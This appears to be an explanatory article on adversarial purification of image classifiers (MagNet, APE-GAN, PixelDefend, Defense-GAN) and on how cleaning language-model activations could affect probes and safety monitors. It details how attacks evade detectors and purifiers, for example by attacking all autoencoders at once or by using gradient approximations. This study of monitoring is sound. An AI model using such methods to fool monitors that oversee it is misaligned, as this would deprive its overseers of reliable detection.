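# What adversarial purification with generative models teaches about projecting activations onto a learned manifold

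## Adversarial examples, learned manifolds and the question about monitors

Adversarial purification defends an image classifier against tampered images. A generative model, a neural network that has learned to produce data like its training data, makes a cleaned copy of each incoming image, and the classifier labels the copy. The idea is that natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images, an attacker's changes push an image out of that region, and the generative model moves it back. Researchers have since applied the same operation to the vectors of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Developers also use those vectors to detect misuse, so cleaning them might remove the signs that detection depends on.

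### Adversarial examples and the limit on the change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately made small changes to so that a model gets it wrong. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended classifiers, defines this formally. Let x be an image with the correct label y. A vector δ is a successful adversarial perturbation if the classifier's top-scoring class for x + δ differs from y and δ belongs to an agreed set of permitted changes. Researchers keep that set small enough that the true label should stay the same.

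Two measures of the size of δ are standard. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the usual L∞ limit is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range, which a person will hardly notice. The usual L2 limit is 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this allows a change of little more than two steps per value, though the attacker may instead concentrate the change on a few pixels.

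Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, because that would mean searching every permitted change. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower the figure, so a defence can look strong because the attack was weak. The benchmark assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the defended system. It also excludes classifiers that make random choices or run an optimisation loop on each input, because these features often obstruct standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Purifiers tend to have one feature or the other, so their reported figures need more scrutiny than most.

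*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the benchmark's entries with undefended classifiers. The most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 labels 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of clean images correctly, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images. The defended models were adversarially trained, meaning their training data included attacked images. Purification is meant to protect a classifier without retraining it.

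### Activations, probes and monitors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer, usually for one token. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the most important activation is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token embedding (the vector that first represents the token) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

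A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind is linear. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines a linear probe as one that multiplies the activation at each token by a learned weight vector, averages the results over the tokens, converts the average to a score between 0 and 1, and triggers an action if the score exceeds a threshold. A monitor is any detector that reads inputs or activations and raises an alarm, such as a probe with a threshold or a second language model that reads the conversation.

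Probes are attractive because they need little extra compute, since the monitored model has already computed the activations. Google has put probes of this kind into its Gemini models. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on the residual stream of a much larger model. At a setting that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language model reading the text. However, Kramár and colleagues warn that probes can fail on inputs unlike their training data; theirs had trouble with long documents after training on short ones. This risk also matters for any procedure that alters activations before a probe reads them.

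### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved and of many dimensions, inside a larger space. A crumpled sheet of paper in a room is a two-dimensional example. According to the manifold hypothesis, real high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the evidence. Setting every pixel at random would practically never produce a natural photograph, yet one can always deform a natural photograph slightly to get another. Studies of common image collections have also consistently found that the images vary in orders of magnitude fewer directions than they have pixels.

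*Manifold learning* (2023), a review, states the assumption loosely, as data lying "on or near" a manifold. It notes that the existing statistical tests of this assumption are not yet practical because they require facts about the manifold that are usually unknown. The loose wording matters here because writers use "the manifold" for three separate things.

In one sense, the manifold is the exact set of points that can occur. For activations, this is the set of vectors that the network would compute for some input. Any activation produced by an attacker's prompt is in this set, however strange it is, so anyone who calls it "off the manifold" must be using "manifold" in another sense.

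People who call an input "off the manifold" often mean that it lies outside the region where the data are dense. *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps* (2024) separates the two ideas by giving the manifold an "internal density", which can vary from one part to another. A rare but genuine photograph is on the manifold, but in a region where the density is low.

The region that a particular model has learned from a particular training set is the only one of the three that a defence can use, and it may not match the other two. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) proves that a flexible model trained by a standard method can find the surface but learn the wrong distribution of data on it. In a small experiment in *Blind Image Restoration via Merging the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), the data lay on a circle, more densely on its upper half, and a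 diffusion model placed most of its reconstructions in that half.

The ambiguity also affects the definition of an attack. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017), an early purification defence, counts an input as normal if the natural process behind the data produces it with non-negligible probability, and its definition requires an adversarial example not to be normal. Croce and colleagues don't require this. The difference matters because moving an input back to the data manifold does nothing about adversarial examples that are already on it, and *Fortified Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work that found such examples.

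### Projection by denoising

In geometry, the projection of a point onto a set is the nearest point of that set. Purification is meant to do something similar, but nobody has a formula for the set of natural images, let alone the set of ordinary activations, so a learned model has to approximate the set.

The simplest stand-in is an autoencoder, a network whose encoder turns the input into an internal code and whose decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Training limits what the code can carry, so the network learns to rebuild ordinary inputs well but loses whatever they do not contain. A denoising autoencoder is trained to recover clean examples from copies with random noise added. Diffusion models extend this to a range of noise levels. To purify an image with a diffusion model, the defender adds enough noise to drown out the attacker's changes, and the model then removes the noise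 in many small steps.

*Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (Permenter and Yuan, 2023) explains why removing noise resembles projection. If the data lie on a manifold of d dimensions in a space of n dimensions, and n is much larger than d, then random noise points almost entirely away from the manifold, because most directions do. Only about d/n of the noise's squared length runs along the manifold. For a 30-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, that is about 1%. A network that learns to remove such noise therefore learns to do nearly what projection does, which is to move a point to the closest point on the manifold. This argument assumes random noise, but an attacker can choose a change that runs along the manifold.

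Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what the ideal denoiser does. Let p(x) be the density of the clean data, σ the standard deviation of the noise and r(x) the network's output for input x. Training minimises the average squared distance between the output and the clean original. The best possible answer is then an average over all clean points that could have led to x, with more weight on those that are common in the data and close to x. As the noise shrinks, this average satisfies

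(r(x) − x)/σ² ≈ ∇ log p(x).

The right-hand side, which statisticians call the score, is the direction in which the logarithm of the density rises fastest. So the correction r(x) − x points towards more probable data, and it is longer where the density changes more steeply. The network learns this slope from examples alone, without being given p. *Denoising as Projection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related identity that is exact at every noise level if p is replaced by the density of the noisy data, a version of p that gets blurrier as the noise increases. In *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025), raising σ led to projection onto a smoother surface than the true one.

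The result need not hold far from the data, which matters for every defence of this type. Training examples with a little noise added stay close to the data, so the network is barely trained elsewhere. Alain and Bengio show this with points on a spiral. Close to the spiral, the corrections behaved as the theory predicts. Further out, a network trained with too little noise produced corrections in arbitrary directions, and following them could lead to a false resting point where there were no data. Training with larger noise usually fixed this but lost fine detail. A strongly anomalous input may therefore be moved far from where it began without becoming ordinary.

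A two-dimensional example shows what happens to a deviation that stays closer to the data. Suppose ordinary points scatter widely along a horizontal line (variance 1) and narrowly above and below it (variance 0.01). Take a point on the line and push it diagonally. The horizontal part of the push moves it along the line, where data are also common, and the vertical part moves it off the line. If the scatter is Gaussian in both directions, the ideal denoiser multiplies each coordinate by s²/(s² + σ²), where s² is the variance of the data in that direction. At σ = 0.3 it keeps 92% of the horizontal push and 10% of the vertical one. At σ = 1 it keeps 50% and 1%, so the stronger correction also pulls ordinary points towards the middle. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the data lie exactly on a line or flat subspace, the vertical part vanishes and the horizontal part still shrinks. On a curved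 manifold the same split holds locally, but the directions change as the surface curves.

The denoiser does not remove the horizontal push because it receives only the point's current position, not where the point started, and the current position is not unusual.

### Three places for a monitor

Purification therefore works by removing what is unusual, and a monitor may need that information. An attacker's noise is unusual, but so, perhaps, are a language model's activations under a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round its safety training) or in a state its developers have never seen. The denoiser cannot distinguish anomalies that do harm from those that warn of it. How much a monitor loses depends on where in the pipeline it reads the activations.

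A monitor placed before the projection reads the original vector x, so the projection removes no information from the monitor's input. The projection also does not protect the monitor, because an attacker who can perturb x can target the monitor as well as the model. The monitor also evaluates a different vector from the one that shapes the output, since the rest of the network computes with r(x).

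A monitor placed after the projection reads r(x), so it benefits from the cleaning and still has access to anything that runs along the learned region. Whether a given warning sign does so depends on the projecting model's training data. A plain request for malware may be ordinary to a model trained on broad internet text but anomalous to one trained only on harmless conversations. If the projection replaces the residual stream at one layer of a language model, every probe at a later layer also comes after the projection, even if it reads that layer's raw activations.

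The remaining option is to monitor the reconstruction error, x − r(x), or just its length. The error is the part of x that the projection removed, so a system that keeps both r(x) and the error can add them to recover x. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) gives the usual reason for using the length as an alarm, which is that an autoencoder should have a low error on data like its training data and a high error on most other inputs. By itself, however, the error reveals little about a deviation along the manifold. It can also be small where there are few data. By Alain and Bengio's formula, its length follows the steepness of the log-density, which is flat at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a hill. Halfway between two arms of their spiral, where there were hardly any data, the corrections toward each arm cancelled and the error fell almost to zero.

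## MagNet: one autoencoder used both to detect and to repair

MagNet puts autoencoders in front of an image classifier. It rejects an image that differs too much from its reconstruction. If the difference is small, it gives the classifier the reconstruction, which serves as a projection of the image onto the learned manifold, instead of the original.

Meng and Hao Chen designed MagNet to work without examples of attacks. Earlier detectors learned from attacked images and tended to miss other kinds of attack. MagNet's autoencoders learn only from ordinary images. MagNet leaves the classifier unchanged and uses only its output.

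### Detectors and a reformer

Meng and Chen gave two reasons why a classifier mislabels an adversarial example. The image may lie far from the manifold, like a picture with no digit in it given to a digit classifier, so no label is right but the classifier must output one. Or the image may lie just off the manifold, where a right label exists but the classifier generalises badly. MagNet uses detectors to reject the distant images and a "reformer" to repair the nearby ones. It is named after a magnet, which pulls in nearby iron particles but cannot move those far away.

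Write AE(x) for the autoencoder's reconstruction of an image x. The basic detector computes the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖

and rejects x if E(x) is above a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold on ordinary images, so that each detector wrongly rejected at most 0.1% of them on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and 0.5% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they ran two such detectors. One added up the absolute differences over all pixels, and the other used the Euclidean length, which gives more weight to a large difference at a single pixel.

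This detector misses any attack that leaves E(x) small. A small change to an image can still change the classifier's output a great deal, so on CIFAR-10 Meng and Chen also measured how much reconstruction altered that output. Let p be the classifier's probabilities for x, q its probabilities for AE(x), and m the average of p and q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ).

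The divergence is zero if p and q are equal and log 2, about 0.69, if they have no class in common. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog. If the reconstruction gets 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.01. If it gets 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 0.37, and a detector with a threshold between the two would reject the image. A very confident classifier puts almost all its probability on one class both before and after reconstruction, so the divergence can stay near zero even when the scores behind those probabilities change. Meng and Chen therefore divided the scores by a constant, 10 or 40, before turning them into probabilities, which made the divergence more sensitive to these changes.

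If no detector rejects x, the reformer replaces it with AE(x), and the classifier labels that.

The evidence for using both parts comes from an experiment with an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, the strongest that Meng and Chen knew of. At a confidence setting of zero, the attack stops as soon as the wrong class is ahead. Higher settings require a larger lead, which takes a larger change to the image. On CIFAR-10, the reformer was most effective at low confidence and the detectors at high confidence. MagNet did worse in between, where many changes were too large to repair and too small to detect, but it still stopped more than 80% of the attacks.

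### What MagNet achieved while the attacker ignored it

In the main tests, the attacker knew the classifier completely but ignored MagNet when computing the adversarial examples. Meng and Chen counted an example as stopped if MagNet either rejected it or labelled it correctly. On MNIST, MagNet stopped more than 99% of the examples from nine of ten attacks, and 92.0% from the tenth, a version of Carlini's attack that changes as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10, it stopped between 76.3% and 100%, depending on the attack. MagNet also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

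MagNet sometimes defended better against larger changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 76.3% against one attack with an L2 limit of 0.25 and 83.3% against the same attack with a limit of 0.5, although the larger change did more damage to the undefended classifier. We would expect this from a detector that measures distance from the manifold, as long as the attacker isn't trying to keep that distance small.

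A white-box attacker can treat MagNet and the classifier as one larger network and attack that. When Meng and Chen tried this, accuracy fell to 0%. They knew of no way to prevent it, so they borrowed an idea from cryptography and kept part of the system secret. Their grey-box attacker knows the defence's design and training data but not its parameters. For CIFAR-10, they trained eight autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random as the reformer. They left the detectors out of this test because Carlini's attack, as published, could handle only a single network. Accuracy was at or near 0% when the attack targeted the autoencoder in use, above 90% when it targeted a different one, and between 80% and 82% when the reformer was picked at random.

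Guessing accounts for most of the shortfall. An attacker who targets one autoencoder out of eight is wrong seven times in eight, and seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The grey-box figure therefore depends on the attacker targeting only one autoencoder. Meng and Chen assumed that an attacker could not feasibly fool every possible autoencoder with the same image.

### An attack on the whole system

That assumption did not survive the year. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, kept to the grey-box setting and trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16. They then looked for an image x′ that minimised

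‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ_c(x′) + d·ℓ_d(x′).

The squared distance keeps x′ close to the original image x. The classifier loss ℓ_c measures how far the attacker's chosen wrong class is from being the top prediction after reconstruction, summed over the attacker's reformers. The detector loss ℓ_d sums the amounts by which the attacker's detectors exceed their thresholds, and it is zero once none of them would reject the image. A search finds suitable weights c and d. Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of ordinary images where MagNet rejected 0.1%, so that an image that passed theirs would probably pass the real ones too. Ordinary gradient descent was enough to solve the problem. Later purifiers with obfuscated gradients, which the defence makes useless to an attacker, required more inventive attacks.

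The attack relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others that perform the same task. An image that gets past 32 autoencoders at once is likely to get past another with the same design. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, even though the attacker had to reach a randomly chosen wrong class rather than the easiest one.

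MagNet made the attacker's changes larger. The mean L2 distance from the original rose by 37% on MNIST, from 1.64 to 2.25, and by 50% on CIFAR-10, from 0.30 to 0.45. But the CIFAR-10 figure is below 0.5, the usual limit in robustness tests, and the attacked images still look like the originals.

The two parts failed together because the basic detector is designed to measure the size of the reformer's correction. An attacker who keeps that correction below the threshold therefore also limits how far the reformer can move the image. Extra detectors of this type add little if they learn nearly the same manifold. The divergence detector also uses the classifier's output, but an attacker can evade it by making the classifier wrong in the same way before and after reconstruction.

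An attacker does not even need to know about MagNet to get past it. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked the undefended classifier with a method that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. This cancels small changes to unimportant pixels and concentrates the attack on the rest. About 90% of these examples got past MagNet on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, most easily at the middling confidence levels where Meng and Chen had found their dip. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce its best published results, so the attack may have succeeded partly because their copy was weaker. On MNIST, however, the same copy stopped at least 90% of the examples from Carlini's L2 attack.

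They also tried to strengthen MagNet. Adding divergence detectors on MNIST cut the attack's best success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%. Using 256 filters per autoencoder layer instead of three raised the best success rate from 90.2% to 94.3% on MNIST and from 79.8% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10, although the larger autoencoders defended better against the L2 attack. The increases may have occurred because an autoencoder with more capacity also reproduces more of the attacker's changes. Whatever the cause, a network that reconstructs ordinary images more faithfully is not necessarily a better filter.

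### APE-GAN: a repair that moves the image further away

*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) repairs attacked images but does not detect them. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator receives an attacked image and is trained to return the clean original. Its loss combines the squared pixel difference from the original with a penalty for output that the discriminator can recognise as generated. All the attacked training images came from one fast attack that changes every pixel in a single step.

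The generator still seemed to work against other attacks. Under Carlini's L2 attack, it cut the classifier's error rate from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10. But Shen and colleagues had computed the attacks on the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner changed their standard attack only by passing each candidate image through the generator before the classifier, and it succeeded every time. The mean distance rose only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

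The generator's "repair" moved the attacked images further from the originals, increasing the mean distance from 4.3 to 5.8 in this comparison. It also made faint lines from the attack more pronounced.

Projection can move an attacked image farther from the original even when the generator is well trained. If the projection returns the point on the manifold nearest to the attacked image x′, that point is no farther from x′ than the original image x is, because x is also on the manifold. By the triangle inequality, the projected point is at most twice as far from x as x′ is. On a flat manifold, projection never increases the distance to x, but on a curved one it can if the attacker pushes the image towards a part of the manifold that belongs to another class.

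### Ten detectors

If repair is this fragile, a defender might give up on it and only try to detect adversarial examples. In 2017 many researchers thought detection was easier, since a detector does not need to find the right label. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) argued that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than the original data, so statistical tests can detect them.

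Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, not including MagNet. Six did markedly worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them, because the designers had used weak attacks. Against a white-box attacker, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped appreciably only on simple data. The attack method was much the same as the one used against MagNet, which is to minimise one function that is low when the classifier is wrong and the detector does not flag the input.

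Several of the ten detectors resemble current methods that use activations. One used a small extra network to read the classifier's internal layers, much as a probe does. It caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the attacker unaware of the detector, it caught 81% but also flagged 28% of ordinary images. A white-box attacker evaded it completely. Another detector estimated how densely the training data lay around an image's activations in the last hidden layer and flagged images in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time, although the attacker had not tried to achieve this.

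Carlini and Wagner also tested a linear projection using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. They mapped MNIST images onto the leading directions and back, which puts each image on a flat surface of lower dimension, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier was accurate but no more robust than one without the projection, because the attacker could make the whole perturbation within the directions that the projection kept.

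A related detector, which flagged unusual activity in the minor directions, worked on MNIST because attacks tend to alter the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in ordinary digits. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between adversarial and ordinary images disappeared. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found a property that distinguishes the two in general.

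The most durable of the ten ran the classifier many times with random units switched off and flagged images on which the runs disagreed. White-box attacks still succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 they needed changes about five times as large, which were still too small to see. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) also uses secret randomness, and reports detection rates of 84–90% against attackers who know the detector's architecture but not a secret string of bits. MagNet's grey-box figure was similar before anyone attacked all of its possible autoencoders together.

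### From detection to classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) explains why so many detectors disappointed. Tramèr's detector is a classifier with one extra output, "reject". It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. He proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier without a reject option that is at least as robust at distance ε/2.

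The classifier first runs the detector on the possibly attacked image x̂. If the detector returns a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. When the attacker has moved the original image x by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any other image in range is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so if the detector accepts it, its label is correct.

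Detection can work at distances where repair fails, but only up to about twice as far. A toy case on a number line shows where this factor of two comes from. Put a cat at 0 and a dog at 10, and let the detector accept only points within 1 of either. The detector is robust at distance 8, since a cat has to move at least 9 to be accepted as a dog. To repair a rejected point, the classifier searches for accepted points within 4 of it, half the detector's distance. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only near 0, and answers "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 6, the detector still rejects it, but the classifier searches from 2 to 10, finds only dog points, and answers "dog".

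The search is far too slow to run on a real network, but Tramèr offers the classifier as a plausibility check. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255 would imply a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known result at the time was about 79%. For 12 of the 14 published detectors he checked, the reported results implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art. One detector's reported 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that ignored the detector.

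The check cannot prove a detector's results wrong, because they could be right if unlimited computing time made robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts this, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computation, and his construction needs no extra data. Results from defences with mathematical guarantees, which weak attacks cannot inflate, also support his view. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and the best such detector 37% at 8/255, which is very close to the theorem's prediction of similar accuracy when the classifier faces perturbations half as large.

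Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, reach a similar equivalence for classification without the slow search or any limit on how far the attacker moves the input. They turn a repair into a detector by running both the original model and the repaired one and raising an alarm if the answers differ. MagNet's divergence detector is a soft version of this. The method works only when each input has one correct answer. When many answers are acceptable, as in text generation, disagreement does not imply an error, and the equivalence can fail. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which a defender can repair attacked inputs but provably cannot detect them. The task is artificial, built out of encrypted messages, so it remains open whether the equivalence also fails for language models.

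### Anomalies that nobody designed

Tramèr's proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for a sticker-like patch on an image, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't obey it. More important for monitoring, the theorem covers only inputs that an attacker has moved a limited distance from a clean original with a known label. A picture of a tiger given to a digit classifier has no such original and no correct label. The same is true of a language model's activation in a state its developers never saw, unless someone steered it there from an ordinary state. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how well a detector could catch these cases.

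Carlini and Wagner's attacks don't settle the matter either, since they depend on someone minimising the detector's score. Without such an attacker, a threshold on the reconstruction error may work well, as it did for MagNet against attacks that ignored the detector. But Meng and Chen tested only adversarial examples, so their results don't show how often it would flag a tiger. Tramèr's definition would also be the wrong measure for such a monitor, because it counts every rejection of a clean test image as an error, and a safety monitor may be meant to flag genuine but rare inputs.

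## PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, and the discovery of obfuscated gradients

Ordinary gradient descent broke MagNet because an attacker can easily compute gradients through its autoencoder. Two later defences replaced the autoencoder with a slower procedure that processes each image in many steps. PixelDefend edits an image one colour value at a time, and Defense-GAN searches for a generated image that resembles the input. Both appeared at ICLR 2018 and reported high robust accuracy. Their designers attacked the complete systems and mostly failed, largely because the many steps left those attacks without usable gradients.

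### PixelDefend: editing an image towards higher probability

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, started from the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie where training data are scarce, so the classifier has not learned what to do there. To test this, they needed a model that assigns a probability to any image. They used a PixelCNN, a network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it. The product of these predictions is the probability of the whole image:

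p(X) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The PixelCNN was trained only on clean images, without information about the attacks or the classifier. It still assigned adversarial examples probabilities typically several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean images.

Song and colleagues turned this probability into a p-value by ranking the image X among the N training images:

p-value = (1 + number of training images no more probable than X) / (N + 1).

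CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If the PixelCNN assigns 499 of them a probability no higher than that of an input X, the p-value is 500/50,001, or about 1%, and a detector with a threshold of 5% would flag X. An image with an unusually high probability gets a high p-value and passes. A low p-value also doesn't mean that the classifier will mislabel the image. Random noise of up to 8/255 clearly lowered the p-values, but the classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly.

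PixelDefend repairs an image by looking for the most probable image within a small box around it, in which no colour value moves by more than a set amount. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set this limit at 16 steps out of 255, so a value of 120 could become anything from 104 to 136. This was twice the usual attack limit, so the box would normally contain the clean original. The box contains too many images to search them all, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the image less probable. PixelDefend therefore goes through the image once, in reading order. At each position, it takes the PixelCNN's probabilities for all 256 possible values, given the values already edited, and picks the most probable one within range.

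In the main tests, the attacker knew the classifier's weights but ignored the purifier. The strongest attack at 8/255 cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend raised it to 46% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. With an adversarially trained classifier and a variant of PixelDefend that leaves probable images unchanged, accuracy under attack reached 70%, compared with 32% for the best earlier defence in the comparison.

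Purification also made the attacks harder to detect. After PixelDefend edited the images, their p-values barely distinguished those from the two subtlest attacks from clean ones. Song and colleagues count this as a success because the images had moved back towards the training data. But a monitor that applied the same test after purification would do little better than chance on these attacks, including on the images that the classifier still got wrong.

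### Defense-GAN: searching for the nearest generated image

The generator of a generative adversarial network turns a short random vector z, called a latent code, into an image G(z). Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a generator on clean images. To purify an input x, they look for the code

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖²

and give the classifier G(z*) instead of x. The search starts from several random codes, runs gradient descent from each, and keeps the best result. In most tests it took 200 steps from each of 10 starting points.

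The generator's range, the set of all images it can produce, serves as the learned manifold here, and the search approximates a projection onto it. A perfect search would also give the distance from x to the range, and Samangouei and colleagues used the search's estimate of this distance to flag adversarial images, much as MagNet does. This worked well against a fast one-step attack but poorly when the attacker's changes were very small.

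Lengthening the search improved accuracy on clean images but eventually reduced it on attacked ones. On MNIST, accuracy on clean images rose from 92.7% with 25 steps to 99.6% with 1,600. Under the one-step attack, accuracy peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and then fell to 90.8%, because the longer search also reproduced some of the attacker's changes.

Defense-GAN's white-box results were far better than MagNet's. One MNIST classifier kept 98.9% accuracy under Carlini's attack with Defense-GAN and 3.8% with MagNet. Samangouei and colleagues credited the search, since an attacker would have to compute gradients back through all 200 steps. They noted that accuracy under a one-step white-box attack was 94.7% with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200. However, another of their classifiers improved more over the same range without any attack, from 92.7% to 98.6%, so the longer search may just have produced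 better reconstructions.

### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

Most strong attacks rely on the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that is high when the classifier is wrong. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. Projected gradient descent, the standard iterative attack, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts the total change back to the permitted limit, and repeats. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the attack fails and the defence looks robust, even though adversarial examples still exist.

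Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence causes this:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes an operation without a useful slope, such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be no help on the next.
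- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long computations. Calculus multiplies one factor for each step, so if each of 200 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than a billionth of it is left.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both have vanishing or exploding gradients. Song and colleagues saw the symptom when they attacked a version of PixelDefend written out as one very deep network. After about ten hours, the attack had returned 100 images identical to the originals. The researchers took this as evidence that adversarial examples against the whole system were hard to find.

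A sign of obfuscated gradients is that an attacker with more power does worse than one with less. Normally, an attack that takes many small steps should work better than one that takes a single large step, and a white-box attack should beat a black-box attack, in which the attacker cannot see inside the system. An attack with no limit on how much it changes the image should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the image entirely. Athalye and colleagues add that random guessing should not find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and that attacks should succeed much more often when the limit is much larger.

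Defense-GAN failed at least two of these checks. Carlini's attack, with no limit on how much it could change an image, fooled the most vulnerable model on only about 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. Black-box attacks were also more effective than white-box ones in Samangouei and colleagues' own results. On MNIST, the one-step attack left one classifier with 98.8% accuracy when the attacker knew the system, and 93.1% when the attacker worked from a substitute model. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the figures were 87.9% and 58.6%.

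### Two tools for attacking through a purifier

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with purifiers that have no useful gradient. Let g be the purifier and f the classifier's loss, so the attacker wants to raise f(g(x)). The attacker can run g but cannot usefully differentiate it. However, a purifier should return an image close to its input, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat g as if it returned its input unchanged. The gradient is then approximately

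∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

The attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, uses that gradient to change the unpurified image, and repeats.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of ten. Changing a pixel from 42 to 43 has no effect because both become 40, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA instead uses the classifier's gradient at the rounded value, 40. If that gradient points towards a brighter pixel, the attack keeps raising the pixel from 42 until it passes 45 and rounds to 50.

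The attacker uses the approximation only to compute the gradient, and must still run the real purifier to find out where the image ends up. An attacker who leaves the purifier out altogether is attacking the bare classifier, which Athalye and colleagues found completely ineffective against PixelDefend. Because BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps than usual. If the purifier changes its input a lot, the attacker can compute the gradient through any differentiable function that behaves similarly.

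Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. It comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who wanted to make objects that fool a classifier from any angle. They printed a turtle in 3D with a surface pattern that led the classifier to label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Let t be a random transformation, such as a change of viewpoint or a defence's random choice. The attacker averages the gradient over n random draws:

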